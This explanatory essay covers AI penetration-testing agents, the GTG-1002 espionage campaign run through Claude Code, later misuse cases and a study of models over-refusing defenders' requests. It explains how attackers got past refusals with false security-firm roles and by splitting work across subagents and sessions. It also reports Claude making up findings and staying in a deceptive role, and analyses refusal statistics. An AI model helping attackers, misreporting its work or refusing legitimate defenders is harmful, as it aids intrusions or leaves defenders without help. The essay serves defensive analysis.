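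Two later systems, Incalmo and MAPTA, also did well on practice targets but found nothing on the university's network. In Incalmo, a planning model chooses broad tasks and expert agents carry them out. *Incalmo* (2025) reports that the system reached critical assets in 37 of 40 test networks, and that each successful attack cost at most $15. MAPTA has a coordinator, agents that do the work in closed environments, and a validator that tests each claimed exploit. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) reports that MAPTA solved 76.9% of 104 web challenges for $21.38 in total.

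### What each part of ARTEMIS is for

Single agents tend to stop too soon. In the university test, Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes. CyAgent, a simple single-agent harness from earlier security research, took just under two hours. Both mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanner can find.

The supervisor is meant to keep the work going. Before the supervisor starts, ARTEMIS writes a long list of tasks and divides the larger ones into smaller ones. The supervisor works through this list and keeps notes. If it decides it has finished before time runs out, the harness summarizes the progress, clears the context window and starts a new session from the summary. The new session can use a different model, which may try something the last one did not.

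A single agent also has to investigate one thing at a time and remember the rest. One of the human testers, who had the same limit, noted a directory server but never returned to it, though others reported it as vulnerable. ARTEMIS can instead start a subagent for each promising machine, with no limit on the total. In the test, it ran an average of 2.82 subagents at once, and at most eight.

The subagents are modified copies of Codex. For each task, a separate module writes a system prompt that suggests suitable tools and ways of working, so ARTEMIS does not depend on a fixed set of specialists. Lin and colleagues also consider this prompt critical for keeping the subagents within the permitted scope. Using a separate module should make the scope less likely to get lost than in the photo-sharing example, although a model still writes the prompt. The supervisor can also read a subagent's log,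 not just its final message.

The triage module filters out false reports. It checks that a finding describes a plausible flaw, is in scope and is not a duplicate, and then tries to reproduce it. If the finding fails, the module sends the supervisor an explanation of the problem. If it passes, the module rates its severity and writes the report.

The ARTEMIS harness gives the model no new knowledge of security. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises with small, separate targets, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the exercises inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They expected the harness to help on long tests with many machines.

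### The network and the scoring

The university's computer science network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and five of the sections were accessible only through a private connection. Every tester got an account with a student's permissions. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, and no agent went out of scope. The university's IT staff also monitored the network.

The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which only the first ten counted. Each valid finding earned a score:

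score = technical complexity + severity weight

Technical complexity is the difficulty of finding the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it, each rated from 1 to 10. If the tester confirmed the flaw without exploiting it, the formula subtracts a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding the full amount. The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational.

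A critical flaw with a difficulty of 2 to find and 8 to exploit earns a tester 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 points if they exploit it, and 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4 if they only confirm it. The formula therefore gives more points for technical skill. A client might care more about an easy flaw that anybody could use, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that normal penetration tests prioritise such flaws.

### How ARTEMIS compared with the professionals

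Lin and colleagues ran two versions of ARTEMIS. A1 used GPT-5 throughout, while A2 used Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents and switched its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A2 scored 95.2, behind the best professional's 111.4 and ahead of the other nine professionals. A1 scored 53.2 and came seventh of the 15 people and agents that submitted any findings.

A2's high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. It was second on severity alone, and third on both technical complexity and the number of valid findings. But each version ran only once, and the researchers considered the sample too small for meaningful statistical tests. The best professional had a head start, having studied the public part of the network before receiving a machine to work from. ARTEMIS may also have had an advantage if the scored runs used the second version of its harness. The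 researchers based that version on a comparison between an agent's work and that of one of the strongest professionals on the same network.

The agents submitted invalid reports far more often than the professionals did. A2 and A1 each submitted 11 findings, of which 9 and 6 were valid, respectively. Seven of their 22 reports were wrong or duplicates, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. The triage module evidently missed these seven. In one case, the server returned a success code after ARTEMIS tried a default password, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed at once.

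ARTEMIS also missed a critical finding because of this difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a remote console that gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the console's settings and moved on. The best professionals were also more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding as soon as it had one. Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS once. Modern browsers could not load an old server's page, so the professionals gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

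To learn why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, the researchers gave A1 hints about four that the professionals had found. For each flaw, they ran one trial of up to two hours at each of five hint levels. A1 found the intended flaw in 8 of the 20 trials, and found all four at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that A1 had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. That seems reasonable, although with so few trials, luck could explain much of the pattern.

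The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version was A1, which placed seventh. A2 cost $59 an hour, almost exactly the hourly equivalent of an average US penetration tester's salary. At those rates, ten hours cost about $182 for A1 and $590 for A2, or roughly $30 and $66 per valid finding. These figures cover only model fees and exclude the cost of the people who watched the agents. The salary figure likewise excludes an employer's other costs.

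### Why some agents refused

Most of the agents received the same instructions, which told them to find and exploit flaws in the listed parts of the network and prohibited certain actions. The instructions implied that the test was authorized but never stated that the university had agreed to it. Incalmo and MAPTA could accept only the list of targets.

| Harness | Model | Valid findings / submitted | Score |
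|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS (A2) | Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, mixed supervisor | 9 / 11 | 95.2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 7 | 23.6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused | – |
| ARTEMIS (A1) | GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Refused | – |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | Stalled | – |

Incalmo's problem was different from the other two. It follows a rigid plan of tasks and got stuck while still surveying the network.

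Lin and colleagues attribute Claude Code's refusal to its specialization for software engineering, which they say triggers Claude's refusals of offensive tasks. The model's training cannot be the whole cause. Claude Sonnet 4 did all the subagent work in A2, where it and Claude Opus 4 were among the supervisor models, and the researchers saw no refusals in either ARTEMIS run. Claude Sonnet 4 also worked inside CyAgent. GPT-5's behavior varied by harness too, as it refused inside MAPTA but not inside three others.

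Specialization for software engineering doesn't fully explain the refusal either. Codex is also a coding harness, and GPT-5 carried out the task inside it. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with a DeepSeek model on penetration-testing exercises, and it outscored most of the specialized systems they tested. The refusal therefore probably came from the combination of Claude with something in Claude Code's instructions, possibly the system prompt's restrictions on security work. ARTEMIS's subagents instead worked from prompts written for a security task.

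Each subagent also received only part of the job. An instruction to examine one server may look less alarming than one to attack a university's whole network. Attackers can exploit this through request segmentation, but splitting the job did no harm here because the university had agreed to all of it.

The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, because moving from Claude Code to ARTEMIS changed the prompts, the tools, the division of the work and the supervisor model together. Claude Code and MAPTA refused "out of the box", but this doesn't show how often they would refuse or whether a plain statement of permission would have prevented the refusals. A controlled test would change only the system prompt and repeat each condition many times.

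The result does show that a model's refusal in one harness gives little protection against the same model in another. Avoiding the refusal helped an authorized tester here, but someone without permission would have given ARTEMIS much the same text. Lin and colleagues still published its code, arguing that such tools are easy to build and that defenders need affordable ones. Zhu and colleagues had withheld theirs after OpenAI asked them to keep their agents confidential.

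### Several agents against one at the same cost

A1 scored 53.2 and Codex scored 38.6 with the same model, and A1's subagents were modified copies of Codex. The gap could come from using a team, but A1's extra work alone could also explain it. A1 worked for ten hours with several subagents at a time, while Codex worked for less than 20 minutes.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from a team at equal cost. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. Then

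I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In experiments on questions that take several steps to answer, with equal limits on the tokens used for reasoning, a single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at all but the smallest budget.

The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this happens. Ten hours of output from 8,000 machines is plausibly long or cluttered enough to cause it.

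Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. The effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70% decline on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Agents working independently multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator. None of these were security tasks, but the pattern resembles ARTEMIS's performance. ARTEMIS was good at surveying thousands of machines, which divides easily, but the best professionals were better at getting deeper into a network from one foothold, which takes a sequence of dependent steps.

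A smaller experiment found no clear benefit from using several agents. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic, giving both the same number of model calls to improve their prompts. After this step, the team succeeded on 76.9% of simulated household tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The model was small, and a stronger one might make better use of separate roles.

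Research on penetration testing is more mixed. Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialized systems on the same model, and three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, single agents used more tokens per call than most of the teams, because each team member carried only part of the context. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a review, describes teams as much better at dividing tasks and at long-range reasoning, but Peng's results suggest that this advantage often doesn't lead to better scores.

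Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) provide the closest comparison on cost. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, they ran plain Codex with GPT-5 on the 104 web challenges that MAPTA had attempted with the same model.

| System | Challenges solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, one pass | 76.9% | $21.38 |
| Plain Codex, average of two passes | 67.3% | $27.71 |
| Plain Codex, solved in either of two passes | 77.9% | about $55 |

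Dhakal and colleagues point out that two passes of plain Codex match MAPTA's coverage, but they cost more than two and a half times as much. The comparison is rough because the researchers took MAPTA's figures from its own paper and had to repair about 40 of the challenges before running Codex. With the newer GPT-5.5, plain Codex solved 92.3% per pass, at $69.53. Changing the model added 25 percentage points, more than MAPTA's 9.6-point lead over plain Codex on GPT-5.

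Teams can also work faster at about the same cost. In *VEXAIoT* (2026), agents took 8 minutes 31 seconds to complete ten attacks on a deliberately vulnerable practice system one after another, and 3 minutes 50 seconds when some ran in parallel, with about the same total token use. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) considers parallel work useful when a target has several independent parts, such as separate machines. The university's network fits that description better than a single web challenge does, so equal-cost results from web challenges may understate what a team can do on that network.

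Lin and colleagues leave comparisons of different agent designs to future work. A direct test would be to run a single Codex agent with the same model and $182 budget as A1, restart it whenever it stopped early, and compare its valid findings with A1's over several runs.

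## GTG-1002: a false professional role in an espionage campaign

In 2025, attackers used a system much like ARTEMIS against about 30 organizations that had not agreed to a test. They ran it on Claude Code and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has observed misusing AI.

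### How the attackers divided the work

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude and publishes reports on selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. People directed that operation throughout, whereas GTG-1002 left much more of the work to Claude.

The first targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days it traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its filters for security misuse and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

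The human operators entered a target. A framework the attackers had written tracked progress, moved the work from one phase to the next and collected results from many sessions. Instances of Claude did the technical work, some as orchestrators and others as subagents with a single task each. Anthropic says Claude divided attacks into tasks, but it also mentions "orchestration logic" in the attackers' software, so it isn't clear how much of the dividing Claude did. This matters for refusals because an instance that plans an attack on a company has more information about the attack than one that tests a single login.

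The framework connected Claude to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for this purpose. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration testing programs, and the attackers had put their effort into connecting them.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack |
| Survey | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Nothing reported |
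| Finding flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other systems | Whether to use them, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Records | Documented the whole campaign | Nothing reported |

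In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours on a break-in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. Claude's records made it easy for a new operator to take over. Anthropic found signs that the attackers later passed their access to other teams.

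### What "80 to 90%" counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude independently carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the steps of the attack, such as surveying a network or sorting stolen files. Choosing the victims and deciding what to steal count as strategy.

Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but gives no formula. It puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which may not be the same as "tactical work". If effort meant time, the two examples would put the human share between 1% and 14%. People may have spent further hours choosing targets and checking results, or the estimate may count something other than time. It's also unclear whether the estimate includes the work of building the framework before the first attack.

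At its peak, the system made thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second. No person could type commands that fast, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast, so the speed is evidence of automation but not necessarily of decisions by a model. Anthropic's better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which fits a model reading stolen files better than one advising a user.

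Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure who controlled the campaign. Human approval took minutes, but it determined whether Claude went from examining a network to breaking into it. A person also directed the final download of data to the attackers' machine, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis from Anthropic.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For instance, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake with a default password. Because of Claude's errors, GTG-1002 had to check every result carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the checking people did, or whether Claude's 80 to 90% share of the work includes time spent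 on false findings.

### Why Claude did not refuse

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the attackers had to overcome that training before the campaign could begin. They did so mainly by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing.

An honest penetration tester would give the same explanation. That kind of explanation was still grounds for helping with exploit development in the December 2025 copy of Claude Code's main prompt, made three months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

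Much of what Claude saw would have supported the attackers' story. They used the same tools as professional testers and, as in a real test, began by surveying the network and searching for flaws. The later stages fit the story less well. A tester might need to show that an outsider could reach a customer database, but would hardly need to sort its contents by their value to an intelligence service. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused, so readers cannot tell whether the later work made Claude more suspicious.

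Dividing the work also hid its purpose. According to Anthropic, each subagent's task looked legitimate when judged by itself, and the instances had no access to the wider malicious context. For example, a subagent could be asked to check whether a login still works on a certain server. The request could come from a system administrator after an employee leaves or from a thief who stole the login, and the subagent may never learn where the login came from.

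Missing background made parts of this attack look like routine maintenance, whereas in the photo-sharing example it could have made an honest test look like an attack to a subagent.

Giving every subagent the full conversation would not have been enough, because the conversation contained the false role. Checking the operators' identities might have exposed the lie. The campaign combined a false role with divided work, and Anthropic did not test them separately, so this case does not show whether either would have worked without the other.

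### What Anthropic could see across sessions

Anthropic caught the campaign by looking at more than one request at a time. It said that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" but did not publish the exact signals.

The provider, unlike a single model instance, has records of when requests arrive, how many come from each account and what the account's other sessions have been doing. For GTG-1002, those records covered work against several organizations at once, sessions that continued over several days, and requests at a rate no person could sustain. The provider can also link accounts to each other, as Anthropic evidently did, since it kept finding accounts to ban during its investigation.

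None of these signs proves an attack, since ARTEMIS also ran for many hours with several subagents at once, and the university had agreed to it. The range of targets is stronger evidence. A security firm could have a contract with one technology company, but simultaneous contracts with technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and several governments would be surprising. A subagent working on one server would have no way to notice the other targets.

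Guru and colleagues give a reason not to judge risk by attack methods alone. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for security misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more. They conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its agents chained the techniques together and chose their next steps without waiting for a person.

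Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The score partly reflects the damage done, so a successful break-in at a government agency would raise it regardless of how the attackers worked. The sample also includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail.

Lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network, was a better warning sign than the number of techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic has since been developing ways to detect patterns that the catalogue does not yet cover, such as long chains of autonomous steps.

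However, a pattern takes time to appear, and the attackers had already broken into a handful of organizations by the time Anthropic finished banning their accounts. Refusing the first request would have prevented this, but at that point there was little to judge by except a plausible story.

### Doubts about the evidence

The November report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own records. SC Media pointed out that disclosures of major incidents often include such indicators, along with outside validation and statements from government agencies. It acknowledged that victims and agencies may need time before they can comment.

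Without this evidence, outsiders had to take the attribution on trust. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* quotes Anthropic's assessment "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the full report doesn't explain the basis for it. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", but it draws on published accounts rather than a separate investigation.

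Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that critics also questioned how much the AI had contributed. When members of the US Congress asked Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) more cautiously called the campaign "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That description fits Anthropic's own account of the approval points better than the report's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" does.

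The 80-90% figure in Anthropic's report is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it answered. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* misread it, asking why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else had to put up with flattery and stonewalling. The question is still fair, and Anthropic could have answered it by publishing a refusal rate.

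The attackers relied on existing tools, and people were automating network scans long before language models existed. If "a handful" means about five, the campaign succeeded against roughly one target in six. There is no comparable campaign by the same group without AI, so this rate doesn't show whether Claude helped them break into more places or only reduced the labour.

Guru and colleagues answered some of these doubts in June 2026. They describe how Claude used a flaw in one victim's public web server to reach internal cloud systems, then used keys it found there to get further. It also adapted to internal systems that nobody had anticipated and prepared tens of thousands of records for removal. A fixed script would have trouble doing that, so these details support the claim that the model made some of the tactical decisions. But they come from Anthropic's own investigation, which outsiders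 can't repeat.

The evidence for later cases is better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators of compromise for several operations. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) writes that security experts largely applauded the report, although Anthropic still did not disclose how much misuse it detects overall. Two months earlier, Microsoft had independently described part of the method used in one Russian espionage operation. This evidence makes a campaign like GTG-1002's easier to believe, but it doesn't confirm the 80 to 90% estimate.

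### False roles and teams of agents in later cases

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable ones, so they show what misuse can look like but not how common it is. Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar frameworks.

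One French-speaking activist used subagents to survey targets, review code and check findings from different models. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organizations, most of them connected with European politics. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations using a lead agent that divided work among many subagents. A Russian-speaking criminal group had agents retest each finding before adding it to a report, much as ARTEMIS does, so some attackers have started to deal with the false findings that slowed GTG-1002.

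More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

False professional roles also appear outside computer security. One user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes this user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. A company in Istanbul presented its product as a tool against disinformation but used it to run about a thousand fake social media accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Claude refused some of the company's requests, including after recognizing one document as political defamation. The company then softened the wording and kept working towards the same result.

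The clearest evidence that divided work weakens refusals comes from an Iranian operation that developed malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A group developing guided rockets in Yemen gave several Claude instances separate roles, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group also split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

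Some tasks look ordinary even on close inspection. A Russian buyer used Claude to evade trade controls through price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which seemed mundane. An app studio in China had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps whose users believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions read like those for a normal role-playing service, and the deception was not visible within any one conversation. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, but Claude stayed in character anyway, so more context would not have been enough to make it refuse.

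People can lose sight of a project's purpose in the same way. Anthropic's discussion of biological research cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it. Its argument is about biology, but GTG-1002 is an example of the same problem in security.

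Account information can also mislead a provider, because attackers can steal accounts. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid service. The activist switched between keys to mix the attack traffic with that of the legitimate owners. An identity check on one of those owners would have succeeded, so to detect the misuse, the provider would have had to notice that the customer's behaviour had changed.

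## The defence-competition study: refusals of legitimate requests

The GTG-1002 attackers got help from Claude by posing as defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from real defenders in the United States' National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. They found that AI models refused requests more often when the defenders mentioned their role. Scale AI supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

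In this competition, student teams defend live networks while a "red team" of security professionals attacks them. Ten regional winners competed in the 2026 final, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). A team loses points whenever the attackers get into its machines and steal data. Alex Levinson, one of the red team's leaders, co-wrote the study. Since the students have permission to defend these networks, Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake.

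Each request was a single message with no earlier conversation. Three models from 2024 answered the requests: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
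| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With listed attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| With the claim removed by rewriting | 13.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about three times as often as Llama 3.3. Some of that gap may come from differences in the requests, since the total of 2,390 isn't divisible by three and the three models therefore probably didn't all answer the same set. The data also contain no requests from attackers, so refusal quality can't be calculated. We can't tell whether Claude would turn away more attackers than Llama or just refuses more of everything.

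### What counted as a refusal

Campbell and colleagues combine three kinds of bad response into one refusal rate: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation or a referral to a professional, and generic advice that avoids usable detail. It makes sense to measure vague advice, because it can be as useless as a refusal to a student whose server is under attack. But the combined rate doesn't show how many of the 291 refusals gave the student no help at all. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post by the lead author on Scale's website, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only, with weak answers being additional.

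The researchers identified refusals with a program that searches each response for set phrases. Some, such as "I'm unable to", are fairly reliable signs of a refusal. Others, such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", are warnings about misuse that can easily appear in a complete answer. If a good reply about firewalls told the student to block potentially malicious traffic, the program would count it as a refusal. Phrases like this are probably most common in answers about malware and hardening, the two categories with the highest refusal rates.

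Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, and it marked 50% of the responses as refusals where the people marked 35%. These figures are enough to work out the rest:

| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Program: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Program: not a refusal | 5 | 95 |

About a third of the responses that the program marked as refusals were therefore not refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That would follow if the 200 responses were typical of the full data, but the program marked half of them as refusals, against 12.2% of the full data. The sample was probably balanced on purpose. If the researchers took 100 marked responses and 100 unmarked ones, the estimated refusal rate for the full data is 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05, or about 12.3%.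 The published overall rate would then be roughly right, because the missed refusals would offset the responses wrongly marked as refusals. Comparisons between small groups are less reliable, because the two kinds of error may not cancel within each group.

### Attack vocabulary and the prediction of refusals

The attack vocabulary is a list of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". The models refused requests containing one of them 2.72 times as often as other requests. Yet the overall rate of 12.2% is barely above the 11.2% for requests without these words, so few requests can have contained them. If *p* is the share that did, then

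30.5*p* + 11.2(1 − *p*) = 12.2

which makes *p* about 5%. The paper gives no counts for the two groups, but the following ones reproduce its percentages:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 36 | 82 | 118 |
| Without | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
| Total | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

On these numbers, 88% of the refusals were for requests that contained none of the eleven words. The list doesn't include "malware" or "attack". Some of the listed words also have harmless everyday uses. For example, a "shell" is also the command line of a Linux computer, and a "dump" can be a database backup.

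Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

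A classifier that knows only whether a request contains a listed word will usually face a tie, because neither request has one. In the table, 12.4% of refused requests and 3.9% of answered ones contain a listed word, so the AUC is

0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039)/2 ≈ 0.54

The paper's classifier also used authorization claims and reached 0.572. So a word can nearly triple the risk of refusal for the few requests that contain it and still explain very little about refusals in general.

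Another classifier, which used text embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings), reached an AUC of 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to refuse anything close in meaning to harmful content, rather than matching keywords. A strict keyword rule looks unlikely, since the models answered 82 of the 118 requests. But the word list's low score is weaker evidence against keyword matching than it appears, because the list would have scored only about 0.66 even if the models had refused all 118.

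The embedding result shows that the content of a request mattered, but a model that judged risk well would produce the same result, because risky requests also resemble one another. One of the students' requests was for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. A model that refused it may have been responding to the tool's usefulness to an attacker rather than to the topic. The researchers leave open what the models had learned to recognize.

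They also write that vocabulary, "not intent", drives refusals. Their data can't show this, because every sender had the same legitimate intent, which left no other intent to compare. They also didn't match requests containing attack words to equivalent requests without them, although the abstract calls the two groups semantically equivalent. A student who writes "payload" is often asking for something different from a student who writes "log file". The appendix describes a rewriting test for vocabulary, but the only results it refers to are for authorization.

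The refusal rates for each type of task have a similar weakness. The 43.8% rate for hardening could come from as few as 16 requests, 7 of them refused, and a 95% confidence interval would then run from about 20% to 70%. The group may have been larger, but it probably wasn't much more than a hundred of the 2,390 requests, because task category should then have predicted refusals better than it did (its AUC was 0.569).

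### Whether claiming authorization made things worse

By the same arithmetic, about 6% of the data, or roughly 135 requests, included an authorization claim. The models refused about 29 of these. At the rate for other requests, they would have refused about 16, so the finding depends on about 13 extra refusals.

The study defined "authorization" loosely. Its program searched for explicit phrases such as "blue team" and "authorized", but also for "competition", "our network" and "defender". A student asking how to configure Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would have counted as claiming authorization.

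The two groups also contain different requests. Students may have said they were authorized mainly when a request sounded bad, or after a model had refused an earlier version. Either habit would put the requests that models are more likely to refuse in the authorization group, so the models would refuse more of that group even if they ignored the claim.

The rewriting test deals with this problem by keeping the task the same. The researchers had a language model remove the claims while preserving the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. At face value, the claims account for 8.1 percentage points, or about 11 requests, of the 10.2-point difference between the two groups.

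However, the rewriting could change more than the claim. In the paper's example, the student wanted the password tool for a competition try-out. Llama refused the original request, then answered a version that called the event a challenge and described its educational purpose differently. Both versions gave the tool a harmless setting, so the example compares two framings.

Chance may also explain part of the fall in refusals. According to the paper, the researchers rewrote requests that the models had refused. If they tested only those again, the number of refusals could not rise, and some requests would have been answered on a second attempt with the same wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this effect on another set of prompts. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of them switched between refusal and answer at the least random setting, and 12% to 24% did so at a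 more random one. Most of those prompts drew consistent refusals, so the borderline ones must have switched more often than average. Campbell and colleagues don't report results from resending the original requests unchanged, which they would need to separate the effect of the claim from chance.

The highest refusal rate in the paper was 50%, for requests that combined attack vocabulary with an authorization claim. The rate for attack vocabulary alone was 28.7%. These percentages are consistent with 5 refusals out of 10 requests and 31 out of 108, and a difference based on ten requests could easily be due to chance.

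Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim might backfire. It may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people trying to get round its restrictions often make such claims. Learning this would be sensible, given that GTG-1002 used the same story. Campbell writes in the post that describing damage already under way seemed to help a little, but gives no figures and adds that the benefit disappeared when a student also used attack vocabulary or claimed authorization.

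For these three models, the study is fairly good evidence that claiming authorization did not help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

### The same flaws under three wordings

Li, Qiu and colleagues controlled the wording better in a later experiment, *Beyond Refusal* (July 2026). They gave models the same flawed code under three descriptions of the job: an ordinary code review, an authorized internal security review, and a review described in professional security terms. They compared two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with public versions of each whose parameters had been edited to weaken refusals.

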